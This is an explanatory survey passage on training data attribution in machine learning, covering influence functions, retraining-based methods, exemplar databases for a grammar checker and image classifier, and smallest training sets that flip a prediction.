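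Redundancy also makes influential examples harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents recovered by TRAK, a widely used gradient-based method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. This is partly because a word the model already predicts confidently has almost no gradient, even if that word states the fact. Yu and colleagues changed the loss used for scoring to remove this effect. On a separate collection of facts, the change improved retraining test results for every method they tried, by up to 4.9 times.

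### A different quantity from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and cold-start retraining into five parts. Three accounted for most of it:

- the difference between a cold and a warm start
- damping, which keeps the parameters near their current values
- unfinished training

The other two errors came from assuming the effect is linear and from approximating the inverse Hessian. In most networks these were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining without the example.

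They named the quantity in question the proximal Bregman response function. In words, it is the result of taking the trained model and making it do worse on one example, while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data as close as possible to what they were. If θₛ stands for the trained parameters and f for the model's prediction, the new parameters minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, f(x_i,\theta_s)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

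D measures how far a new prediction has moved from the old one. For squared error, it is the squared difference between them. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the example z, and the last term, which corresponds to damping, penalises movement of the parameters. The model's own predictions replace the original labels of the other examples, so further training has no effect by itself. In the regression stopped at w = 0.4, without the last term, this quantity for deleting B is -0.048 at x = 2, and the influence formula gives -0.046.

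Bae and colleagues deleted randomly chosen images of handwritten digits and compared the influence estimates with all three possible targets. These are ordinary correlations for the change in test loss:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Bae and colleagues' quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | -0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | -0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | -0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
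| VGG13 | 0.45 | -0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The rank correlations in the last column were lower for some networks, at 0.52 for LeNet and about 0.76 for VGG13 and ResNet-20. The quantity has since become a standard target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for language models. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original formula.

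Whether the new quantity still answers "why this prediction?" depends on what the person asking wants to know. It is well suited to someone cleaning a data set, who wants to find the examples that push the trained model towards wrong answers. But a loan applicant might ask whether the bank's model would have made a different decision if it had never been trained on certain past cases. That question is about cold-start retraining, and the table gives no reason to trust influence scores for it. The new quantity also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If ten examples contain the same information, keeping the predictions on nine of them unchanged also limits the effect of deleting the tenth. An influence score can support the claim that an example pushes the current model towards this prediction, but not the claim that the decision would have been different without that example.

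### Correcting a prediction with a few training steps

Schioppa and colleagues reached a related conclusion by examining five assumptions behind influence methods. They found ways around four. The fifth, that a small change in an example's weight leads to a proportionally small change in the final parameters, fails as training continues. They trained pairs of models on the same batches in the same order, giving 16 examples slightly more weight in one model of each pair, and the two models' parameters moved apart exponentially.

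In one experiment, researchers reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and continued training from a saved model. For BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive sentences from negative ones, the influence scores predicted the changes in test loss well for the first few training steps. The correlation then fell quickly and stayed near zero. For an image classifier, the correlation started lower and also declined.

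Schioppa and colleagues proposed using influence only over a few fine-tuning steps. When a model gets an input wrong, they find the 50 training examples that most support the wrong answer, change their labels to the input's correct label, and fine-tune on them for at most 50 steps. Alternatively, they fine-tune on the 50 examples that most oppose the wrong answer, without changing their labels. For comparison, they relabel randomly chosen examples that have the same label as the wrong prediction.

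Both methods corrected far more of BERT's errors than the random choice did. For the image classifier, relabelling the influential examples raised the success rate by only about 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Fine-tuning on the opposing examples didn't work there because, with ten classes, only 54% of those examples had the input's correct label.

The BERT result shows that the scores can identify examples useful for changing a prediction. But the relabelling can add wrong labels to the data. If a sentence really is negative and supports a wrong "negative" prediction for another sentence, the method relabels the first sentence positive and teaches the model something false. Schioppa and colleagues checked how many of 50 other predictions stayed the same, but not whether predictions on similar inputs improved or got worse. The edit's success also doesn't show that these examples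 caused the error during the original training.

### Learning from random subsets and following the training run

One can also retrain a model many times and learn from the results, rather than approximate retraining. *Datamodels* (2022) trained many image classifiers on random subsets of the data, such as halves, and recorded each one's output for a given test image. It then fitted a linear formula, with one weight per training image, that predicts this output from which images are in the subset. For new subsets, the formula's predictions matched the average output of 100 retrained models almost perfectly.

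This approach handles redundancy better, because a random half of the data often contains one copy of an example without the other. In the regression with two copies of C, if A and B are in every subset, adding one copy of C changes the prediction at x = 2 by -0.95 when the other is absent and by -0.02 when it is present. A datamodel gives each copy the average, about -0.49, whereas leave-one-out would make both look harmless. However, fitting a datamodel requires training a large number of models.

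Another approach follows the example's effect through a single training run. TracIn, an early method of this kind, multiplies the gradients of the training and test examples at several points during training and adds up the results. Schioppa and colleagues object that a sum leaves out how each step affects the next: removing an example at step 10 changes the parameters at step 11, and so every later gradient as well. Unrolled differentiation keeps track of this. If r is the rate at which the parameters change as the example loses weight, η the size of each training step and B the number of examples in a batch, then

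$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta}{B}\, \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

with the last term included only at steps that use the example. The first term carries earlier effects forward. It shrinks them in directions where the loss curves gently upwards, but enlarges them where it curves downwards, which helps to explain why influence becomes so hard to predict over a long run.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute this kind of derivative exactly for the whole training run. They also fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that training on the same data always produces the same model. This removes the part of the error that comes from chance, which no attribution method could predict. One such calculation for a test input can estimate the effect of removing any subset of the training data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). But it takes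 three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for each new test input. It also requires training in which small changes in the weights of examples have regular effects, and researchers sometimes have to set up the training specially to achieve this.

### Many runs and many nearby models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for the randomness of training. Each training run draws one model from a range of possible models, and they define an example's influence as the change in that whole range when the example is removed. In a small regression, removing one example moved the average prediction most, but removing a different example changed the range most. Without this second example, the average shifted only modestly, but the prediction varied much more from run to run. Averaging over runs would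 have hidden its role in keeping the model's answer consistent. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation over long training, even if the loss is not bowl-shaped.

Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, make many small random changes to a trained model's parameters, favouring changes that keep the training loss low, and record the losses on the training example and the test input each time. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss:

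$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on the test loss} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\, L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big)$$

The method works even where the loss is flat in some directions. In retraining tests, it matched the best existing influence functions. It still needs a setting for how far the parameters may move from their trained values, and Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way to choose it. Like ordinary influence functions, the method describes the region around one trained model, so it doesn't show what training from scratch without the example would have produced.

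### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent rank correlations with retraining range from nearly perfect to very poor. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested the removal of one example from one training step, while *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to language models as they acquired new abilities:

| Test | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
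| Ilyas and Engstrom: image classifier, random 1% of the data removed | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom: fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, random 1% removed | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues: further training of GPT-2, one example removed from one step | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues: fine-tuning of Llama 3.2-1B, one example removed from one step | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| *MathaMAGICal*: model with 86 million parameters, full training run | 0.17 to 0.22 |
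| *MathaMAGICal*: model with 152 million parameters, 100-step stretches of training | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The tests differ too much to support a ranking of the methods, but MAGIC did much better than earlier methods in Ilyas and Engstrom's own comparison. The best earlier method reached 0.25 on the image classifier, and on Gemma-2B the earlier methods were no better than guessing. MAGIC's estimates became less accurate as more data were removed, up to 20%, as expected from a straight-line approximation.

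Deng and colleagues traced much of the remaining error to earlier formulas' assumption of plain gradient descent. Most large models instead use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from one step to the next. Accounting for this roughly doubled the correlations for GPT-2. Within each setting, estimates were best when the training steps were small. This finding and the contrast between short stretches and the full run in *MathaMAGICal* support Schioppa and colleagues' view that influence is predictable mainly over short distances. The Gemma-2B result is also consistent with this view, since it concerns only fine-tuning and not the much larger body of text from which the model first learned.

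In *MathaMAGICal*, scores that predicted retraining almost perfectly for the run they were computed on did not predict it for other random starts, batch sizes or training procedures. An engineer who deletes the top-ranked examples and retrains as usual, with a new random start, may therefore not get the predicted change. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the estimates over several runs, which would predict the average result of retraining but multiply the computation needed.

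## Grammar checking: correcting a model by adding to its database

The corrections described so far all involve retraining or fine-tuning a model. The alternative is to edit an exemplar database. In *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2021), Schmaltz tried this method, which he called exemplar auditing, on a grammar checker that raised too many false alarms on newspaper text.

### From a label for the sentence to a score for each word

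The checker learned from 28,700 sentences written by people taking an English exam. The labels showed only whether a sentence contained an error, but the checker had to identify which words were wrong.

The classifier starts with BERT, which turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the sentence. Schmaltz kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained 1,000 filters on top of it, each of which computes one number for every word. For each filter, the classifier keeps only the highest value in the sentence, or zero if no value is positive. It then computes two weighted sums of these 1,000 values, each with its own weights, to get a score for "contains an error" and a score for "correct".

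Each of the highest values came from a particular word, so we can credit its contribution to that word. The score for word n is

$$s_n = b + \sum_{m:\, n_m = n} w_m\, g_m$$

Here g_m is the highest value of filter m, and n_m is the word where that value occurred. The weight w_m is the filter's weight for "contains an error" minus its weight for "correct", and b is the corresponding difference between the two scores' constants. The checker flags a word if its score is positive.

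Suppose there are only three filters and the sentence is "I'm going to reply at your question". The first two filters have their highest values, 4 and 2, at the word "at", and the third has its highest value, 3, at "question". If the weights are 2, -1 and -1, and b is -1, then "at" scores 8 - 2 - 1 = 5 and is flagged. "Question" scores -3 - 1 = -4, and every other word scores -1. The whole sentence scores 8 - 2 - 3 - 1 = 2, so the classifier also labels it as containing an error.

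A classifier can label a sentence correctly but flag the wrong words in it. Schmaltz trained a second classifier whose filters covered three to five words at a time. The two classified sentences almost equally well, but only 27% of the words flagged by the second were real errors, compared with 48% for the classifier with one-word filters. He then trained the one-word filters further, so that every sentence would have at least one word with a negative score, and sentences with errors, but no others, would also have at least one with a positive score. The main news experiment uses this version.

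### Looking up the closest word

A word's vector consists of its 1,000 filter values, taken before the classifier picks out the highest ones. The database stores the vector of every word in the training sentences, along with the sentence, its label and the checker's score for the word. For a new word, the system finds the stored word with the closest vector.

The checker flagged "informations" in "There are some informations you have asked me about", and the closest stored word was "informations" in another learner's sentence. It also flagged "at" in "giving an answer at this question", and the closest match came from a sentence about replying "at your question". A user can immediately see what each pair has in common, though the distance was nearly twice as large for the second pair.

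The matches also give a rule for accepting flags. The system keeps a flag only if

- the checker gives the new word a positive score,
- the checker also gave the closest stored word a positive score, and
- the stored word comes from a sentence labelled as containing an error.

Precision is the share of flags that fall on real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that get a flag. With P for precision and R for recall, the usual score for grammar checkers is

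$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

which gives precision more weight, on the assumption that users mind false alarms more than missed errors. On ordinary learner sentences, the rule raised precision from 54.87 to 63.88 but lowered recall from 29.10 to 20.03. The F0.5 score fell slightly, from 46.62 to 44.43, so on familiar text the rule alone was no improvement.

### Adding 50,000 news sentences

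Schmaltz then added 2,000 news sentences to the test set and treated them all as correct. The checker, which had learned only from exam answers, flagged many of their words, and its F0.5 score fell to 25.76. Without retraining the model, he added 50,000 other news sentences from the same collection to the database, all labelled correct. With the rule in place, the score rose to 42.30.

Schmaltz (2019), in an earlier version of *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, also tried the rule without its last condition, the one about the sentence label. The table compares the results. Its last two columns are estimates, worked out from the percentages and the 7,327 words that the checker flagged at the start:

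| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 25.04 | 29.10 | 25.76 | 1,830 | 5,490 |
| Rule, learner sentences only | 31.29 | 20.03 | 28.13 | 1,260 | 2,770 |
| Rule without the label condition, news added | 30.76 | 19.94 | 27.75 | 1,260 | 2,830 |
| Full rule, news added | 65.08 | 17.62 | 42.30 | 1,110 | 600 |

The full edit removed almost 90% of the false alarms, but also about 40% of the correct flags. The rule caused most of the loss in correct flags, while adding the news sentences removed relatively few. The value of the edit depends on how much false alarms matter. If precision and recall were weighted equally, the score would have risen only from 26.9 to 27.7.

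The third row shows why the labels matter. The checker makes the same kinds of mistake on the stored news sentences as on the new ones. When it wrongly flags a word in a test sentence, the closest stored word is often a word from those news sentences that it also wrongly flagged. The two scores then agree, so comparing them doesn't remove the false alarm, but the stored sentence's "correct" label does.

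Since every added sentence has that label, the edit blocks any flag whose closest match is a news word. It therefore works largely by recognising news text. A system that simply switched the checker off for news would score 46.62, the same as on the original test set and higher than the edited system's 42.30. This behaviour could not lower the score, because every flag on a news sentence counted as a false alarm. If a journalist wrote "informations", the edited system might well match it to a word in a correct news sentence and let the mistake through.

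Adding entries to the database does not change the checker's parameters, word scores or vectors. New entries can block flags but cannot create them, because the first condition requires a positive score from the checker. They therefore cannot correct errors that the checker misses.

### Comparison with retraining

Schmaltz also trained the checker on the same 50,000 news sentences together with the learner sentences. He did this for both versions of the checker, before and after the additional training described above. These are the F0.5 scores on the test set with news:

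| Version | No change | News in the database, with the rule | Trained on news | Trained on news, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before additional training | 23.76 | 44.07 | 28.56 | 40.79 |
| After additional training | 25.76 | 42.30 | 33.25 | 23.31 |

In both cases, adding the sentences to the database worked better than training on them. Schmaltz suggests that the training data had become unbalanced, since the correct news sentences far outnumbered the learner sentences. After training on the news sentences, the second version of the checker had a precision of 61.80 but found only 11.67% of the errors. The first version's score on its original task, checking learner sentences, also fell from 44.98 to 39.57.

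Schmaltz notes that one could give the news sentences less weight during training, but he didn't test this, so the comparison doesn't show that a database beats careful retraining. It suggests a more limited advantage, which is that a database can avoid finding a new balance for every new kind of text. For example, a company could distribute one checker and let each customer add correct sentences from their own field.

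### What agreement with the model proves

In the earlier version of the paper, Schmaltz warns that the approach is "not suitable for model explainability in the formal sense". Very different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same outputs, so interpreting the parameters after training is risky. He presents exemplar auditing as a tool for examining a model and its data.

To find out whether the retrieved words are relevant to the checker's decisions, Schmaltz tested whether they are enough to reproduce them. He replaced the checker's score for a word with a formula that uses only the eight closest stored words:

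$$f_{\text{match}} = \beta + \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \left(\tanh(s_k) + \gamma\, y_k\right)$$

Here s_k is the checker's score for the k-th stored word, and the function tanh maps it into the range from -1 to 1. The label y_k is 1 if the stored word's sentence contains an error and -1 if it doesn't. The weights w_k add up to 1 and are larger for closer words. The formula has only three adjustable numbers: β, γ and one that controls how quickly the weights shrink with distance. Schmaltz set them by making the formula match the checker's output on a set of sentences, without using those sentences' true labels.

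The formula and the checker made the same decision on 96.5% of 14,867 held-out words. High agreement is easy to reach because the checker flags few words. It flags about 8% of the learner test set, so a formula that never flagged anything would agree with it about 92% of the time there. The formula's F0.5 score is 76.9 when the checker's flags are treated as the right answers. The disagreements are informative because they tend to occur on words that the checker gets wrong.

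The formula can also replace the checker. With the news sentences in the database, it scored 46.26 on the test set with news, compared with 42.30 for the rule, and it found more of the errors. When the formula is used in place of the checker, the eight stored words determine the output, given their vectors and scores. New entries could then, in principle, create a flag as well as block one.

For the original checker, agreement proves much less. The checker computes a word's score from its filter values, so words with similar vectors tend to have similar scores, and a formula that averages the scores of close neighbours should agree with the checker most of the time. The news sentences can be the closest match to a word even though the checker never learned from them.

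We therefore can't tell from agreement whether the checker would still flag "informations" if we removed the matching sentence and retrained the checker, or which feature the two sentences share. The checker may have learned that "information" has no plural, or only that this particular spelling appears in sentences with errors. Either would produce the same match. To tell them apart, one could test the checker on other nouns of this kind, such as "advices" and "furnitures", especially ones missing from the training data.

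### Using the matches to decide when to trust a prediction

Matches can also help identify inputs on which a model is unreliable. In one test, Schmaltz kept only learner sentences in the database and accepted the formula's decisions only when the closest match was near enough and the output was far enough from zero. On the test set with news, the F0.5 score rose from 27.0 to 75.8, but the system gave an answer for only 4,180 of the 92,597 words and left the rest for a person to check.

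A user can't tell from such cut-offs how likely an accepted answer is to be right. Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022) try to estimate this in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*. They count how many training examples in a row, starting from the one closest to the new case, were predicted correctly and have the same predicted label as the new case. They also measure the distance to the closest one. They then find labelled cases outside the training set with the same count and a similar distance, and calculate what proportion have each label.

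Their method adds the new case to this group under each possible label in turn. Suppose the group contains 99 words and 95 of them are errors. The proportion of errors becomes 96 out of 100 if the new word is an error and 95 out of 100 if it isn't. A theorem guarantees that one of these two probabilities is correctly calibrated, meaning that among all cases given that probability, the stated proportion are errors. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. News text breaks this condition for a checker trained on exam answers, and Schmaltz and Rasooly claim only modest protection against such changes. Their workshop paper of the same year, *Introspection, Updatability, and Uncertainty Quantification with Transformers*, presents inspecting a model's matches, updating the model and measuring its uncertainty as practical tools for AI safety.

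Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds the same signals into the last step of a classifier. This step normally uses the softmax function, which turns the scores z for the possible answers into probabilities. Schmaltz replaces it with

$$p_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d z_c}}$$

Similarity, q, is the number of matching examples in a row. Distance, d, ranges from 1 for a case identical to a training example to 0 for a case farther away than any seen before. Magnitude is the score, z. If two possible answers have scores of 1 and 0, q is 98 and d is 1, the first answer gets a probability of 0.99. If q is 0 and d is still 1, the probability drops to 0.67. If q is 98 but d is 0, the probability is 0.50, the same as a coin toss, however high the original score.

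Schmaltz tested this on language models that judged whether film reviews were positive. The system accepted an answer only if it met a standard intended to give at least 95% accuracy. With Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, it accepted 68% of the reviews and was right about 99% of those. When he gave it short social media posts instead, an ordinary softmax with a 95% threshold accepted 96% of them but was right about only 78% of those it accepted. The new method accepted about 1% and got all of those right. With a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, and a set of true and false statements, no group of answers met the 95% standard, so the system rejected every statement. Rejecting nearly everything avoids errors, but the rejected inputs then have to be classified another way.

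The system's owner can still add examples to the database after training. This changes q and d, and therefore the classifier's confidence, but not which answer scores highest. As with the grammar rule, an edit can make the system withhold a wrong answer but can't make it give the right one.

### Letting the database choose the answer

*Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage* (Nakata, Ng and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that takes its answers directly from a database of labelled pictures. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, turns each picture into a representation. The system then finds the ten most similar pictures in the database and takes a majority vote of their labels. With 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in the database, it reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for CLIP alone, which matches a picture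 against the names of the possible classes. The search took about a tenth of a millisecond per picture.

In one case, the system mistook a partridge for a ruffed grouse, a similar bird. Of the ten closest pictures, five were labelled "partridge" and five were wrongly labelled "ruffed grouse", including one virtually identical to the picture being classified. After Nakata and colleagues deleted the mislabelled pictures, the ten closest were all partridges, and the system gave the right answer. The examples completely explain the vote here, and anyone could have predicted the effect of the deletion by counting the labels.

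The gain was much smaller across the whole collection. Nakata and colleagues used an existing review of ImageNet's labels to delete about 132,500 pictures, a tenth of the database. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, depending on the network. A vote among ten pictures outweighs most isolated labelling mistakes, so correcting them rarely changes the result.

The database was more useful for adding new classes. Fine-tuning a network on new classes alone tends to make it worse at recognizing the old ones. Nakata and colleagues added 100 classes in groups of five. Their system's accuracy averaged 67.9% over all the stages, compared with 43.9% for the best method that updated the network's parameters. Their system avoided this problem because the old pictures stayed in the database and the network never changed.

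But the fixed network also limits what an edit can do. Nakata and colleagues tried the same ImageNet pictures and labels with two networks of the same design, trained differently. Accuracy was 74.0% with CLIP but only 26.7% with a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The second network often failed to place pictures of the same thing close together.

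## Contesting a decision: which examples would have to go?

Suppose an automated grader gives a student's essay less than an A, and the teacher thinks the grade is unfair. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) suggests a way to dispute it. The grader's owner finds a small set of training essays without which this essay would have got an A, and the teacher argues that those essays were graded wrongly or are irrelevant. In some places people already have a legal right to contest automated decisions. But to use that right in this way, they need to know which training examples a decision depends on, and nobody can read that directly from an ordinary neural network.

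### Letting a simple rule decide

In the wrapper boxes that Su and colleagues build, a simple classifier replaces a neural network's last step, which makes it possible to list the examples behind each decision. They tried three classifiers:

- A nearest-neighbour rule takes the majority label of the five closest training texts.
- A decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the numbers in the representation, then takes the majority label of the training texts with the same answers.
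- A clustering method, which they call L-means, divides the training texts into as many groups as there are labels. A new text gets the majority label of the group with the closest centre.

The list has five entries for the nearest-neighbour rule, at least 20 for the tree and often thousands for the clusters.

Su and colleagues tested this on two tasks with the language models BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large. The first task uses ToxiGen, whose 6,980 training examples are machine-written statements that people rated as toxic or benign. The second uses e-SNLI, whose 549,361 training examples are pairs of sentences, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

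The wrapper boxes lost little accuracy. On ToxiGen, where the original networks scored between 81% and 83%, every wrapper box came within one percentage point of its network. On e-SNLI, where the networks scored between 90% and 92%, the nearest-neighbour rule and the tree lost less than a point, and clustering lost up to 2.8. But the kind of mistake can change even when overall accuracy barely does. With DeBERTa, the original network caught 74% of the toxic statements, while the nearest-neighbour rule caught 68% and the tree only 62%, though both raised fewer false alarms.

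Su and colleagues also tested four larger models without fine-tuning them. Llama 2 7B classified 61% of the ToxiGen statements correctly when prompted directly, and a nearest-neighbour rule on its representations reached 82%. However, the rule used thousands of labelled statements while the model was given none, so the difference is not evidence that the rule is a better classifier.

### Finding the smallest set that flips a prediction

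The list of examples behind a decision is not yet what the teacher needs, because removing one of them may change nothing. Yang and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal, followed by retraining, changes the predicted label. If Z is the training set and ŷ the prediction for the disputed input x, this flipping set is

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq Z} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat y_{\,Z \setminus S}(x) \neq \hat y_{\,Z}(x)$$

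Trying every set of training examples is impractical because the model would have to be retrained for each one. A collection of 6,920 film reviews contains about 24 million pairs and 55 billion triples.

Yang and colleagues use influence functions to avoid the retraining. They estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability, then add up the changes, largest first, until the total is enough to move the probability across the threshold, usually 0.5. If the grader gives "below an A" a probability of 0.62, and the four largest estimated reductions are 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, removing those four essays would lower the estimated probability to 0.49, so they are the proposed set.

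A second version tries to shrink the set. It adjusts the model's parameters as if the proposed examples had been removed, recalculates those examples' influence at the new parameters, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 rounds on average.

Both versions work only for simple classifiers, here logistic regression with two possible labels. These are the results of the second version when the inputs were representations from BERT:

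| Task | Set found | Prediction flipped after retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Essays | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Joy or sadness | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Tweets | 90% | 68% | 569 |

For tweets, removing the proposed set failed to flip the prediction about a quarter of the time, although Yang and colleagues write that removal almost always flips it. The first version proposed larger sets and failed less often, so the shrinking probably makes some sets too small. Adding up separate estimates also ignores redundancy among the examples. Hu and colleagues treat the search for a flipping set as one case of finding the group of examples whose removal has the largest effect. Researchers mostly rely on approximate searches like this one for that broader problem.

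The averages make the typical set look larger than it is. When Su and colleagues repeated the film-review test, half of the successful sets had 76 reviews or fewer. A few sets contain a single example. In one case, a review praised a film for rising above a plot about sex, drugs and show tunes, but the classifier labelled the review negative. Removing one negative review, of a film that mixed "sex psychology drugs and philosophy", reversed the prediction. In another case, an essay about a brave cyclist deserved an A but would have received it only if one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, had been removed.

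### A vote among five neighbours

For a nearest-neighbour rule, nobody needs to estimate anything. Suppose a wrapper box has classified a statement as toxic, and its seven closest training statements, from nearest to farthest, have these labels:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | benign | toxic | toxic | benign | toxic | benign |

The first five vote, and "toxic" wins by three to two. If we delete statement 1, statement 6 moves into the vote and the result is still three to two. If we also delete statement 3, statement 7 moves in. The voters are now 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and "benign" wins by three to two. No single deletion would have changed the decision, so the smallest set of deletions that flips it contains two statements.

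"Benign" wins once the third-closest benign statement is among the five that vote. If m toxic statements are closer than that one, all but two of them must be removed, so the smallest flipping set has m - 2 members. Here m is 4, and removing any two of the four flips the decision, which gives six flipping sets of the same size. Three of them include statement 6, which had no vote in the original decision.

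The size of the set also depends little on how close the vote was. If the five nearest neighbours are toxic and the next three are benign, the vote is unanimous, but three deletions reverse it. The three-to-two vote would take 201 deletions to reverse if statement 7 in the table and the 198 statements after it were toxic and the next were benign. Changing a label is a much stronger edit than deletion, since relabelling any one of the three toxic voters would reverse the original vote.

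Su and colleagues' search deletes neighbours with the predicted label, closest first, until the vote changes. It takes less than a second per case. For the tree and the clusters, they delete examples in batches and refit the classifier each time, then try to reduce the set. They compared these searches with Yang and colleagues' methods, using DeBERTa's representations throughout:

| Last step and search | ToxiGen: flipped | ToxiGen: median size | e-SNLI: flipped | e-SNLI: median size |
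|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Yang's first version | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,447 |
| Logistic regression, Yang's second version | 26% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Clustering | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 78 |

Deleting every example with the predicted label is certain to change the answer, so a flipping set always exists for nearest neighbours. The size of the sets is therefore a more informative result than the perfect score. Yang and colleagues designed their methods for two labels, so their near-total failure on e-SNLI, which has three, is unsurprising. The tree did badly because the search considered only the training texts that shared the disputed text's answers.

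Clustering would be useless for contesting anything, since on ToxiGen it required the removal of 91% of the training data. (That figure may also contain an error. The search is supposed to delete only statements with the predicted label, and the training set has just 5,283 benign statements and 1,697 toxic ones.)

### What the deletion leaves behind

Su and colleagues call these explanations faithful, which is true of the last step. But a text's neighbours depend on the representation, which the network learned from all the training texts and their labels. On ToxiGen, the network separated the two labels so well that one cluster had 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones.

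Deleting 211 statements from the stored collection does not change the network that they helped to train. A network trained without them might place the disputed statement near different neighbours, and the statement could then get either label. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. Testing it would take a lot of computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used about 1,800 retrainings to check how many of 100 test inputs a network would misclassify after such removals. Yang and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem because they used BERT as it was, and the disputed examples played no part in training it.

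Whether deleting essays from an exemplar database is enough depends on the complaint. If the teacher says that some stored essays are poor precedents, deleting them changes the decision immediately, and everyone can check the new vote. If the complaint is that the owner had no right to use certain essays, or that their grades were biased, deletion is only a partial remedy, because the essays still affect the model's representation.

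The larger models' representations worked well only after Su and colleagues had trained a logistic regression on them and used its scores as the new representation. With two labels, those scores amount to one number per statement. The "closest" statements are then the ones the regression scored as about equally toxic, and they may have nothing else in common with the disputed one. The list of voters is still exact, but it gives the person very little basis for contesting the decision.

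The problem with showing only some of the voters also occurred in practice. One ToxiGen statement opposed government services for those who "cannot help themselves". People had labelled it harmful, but the nearest-neighbour rule classified it as benign. Its closest neighbour expressed nearly the same view and was also labelled harmful, so a user who saw only that neighbour would have expected the opposite decision. If the training data are private, as past loan applications usually are, the owner may not be able to show any neighbours.

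### Does a small flipping set count against a decision?

Yang and colleagues suggest having less confidence in a prediction if removing a small set of training examples would reverse it. They found many such predictions that the classifier had made with high probability, so the size of the set provides information that the probability doesn't. They say they have not tested whether small sets indicate fragile predictions.

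A small set should be interpreted with caution. The search looks for whichever examples would reverse the decision, so the set it finds is a worst case, and Hu and colleagues compare such sets to inputs designed to fool a model. Even an excellent model will have some decisions near the border, and those will often have small sets. The cyclist essay is probably one of them, because removing a single essay out of 11,678 can hardly change a logistic regression much. A small set may also mean that only a few relevant precedents exist, and those may be sound.

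A large flipping set doesn't prove that the decision is right, either. It does show that the prediction doesn't depend on just a few examples, as Su and colleagues point out. But if a bank refused good applicants from one district for twenty years, thousands of wrong labels would support the next refusal. The flipping set would then be very large, and the applicant would have to work through thousands of files to challenge the decision. Near-copies of one bad example also enlarge the set.

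So the size of a flipping set measures how sensitive a decision is to its data, and anyone contesting the decision has to argue about the examples themselves. A wrong label is a strong objection. Yang and colleagues would also let the student who wrote about the cyclist object that an example is irrelevant, but that is much weaker. An essay about a memoir may be a good example of work below an A, and a grader has to learn from essays on many subjects. Deleting it because it lowered one student's grade could change other students' grades for no better reason. The grader's owner could also reply with a different flipping set, since there may be several. Yang and colleagues accept that a person has to judge whether the examples are accurate and relevant. The search mainly helps by giving that person fewer examples to read.

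### A language model built to trace its outputs

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released an interpretable language model with eight billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, a paper from August 2026, describes it as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company said it could trace any group of generated words to the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to the training data that "drove the output". In a March post, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company likewise promised to find the training documents that had shaped a harmful answer.

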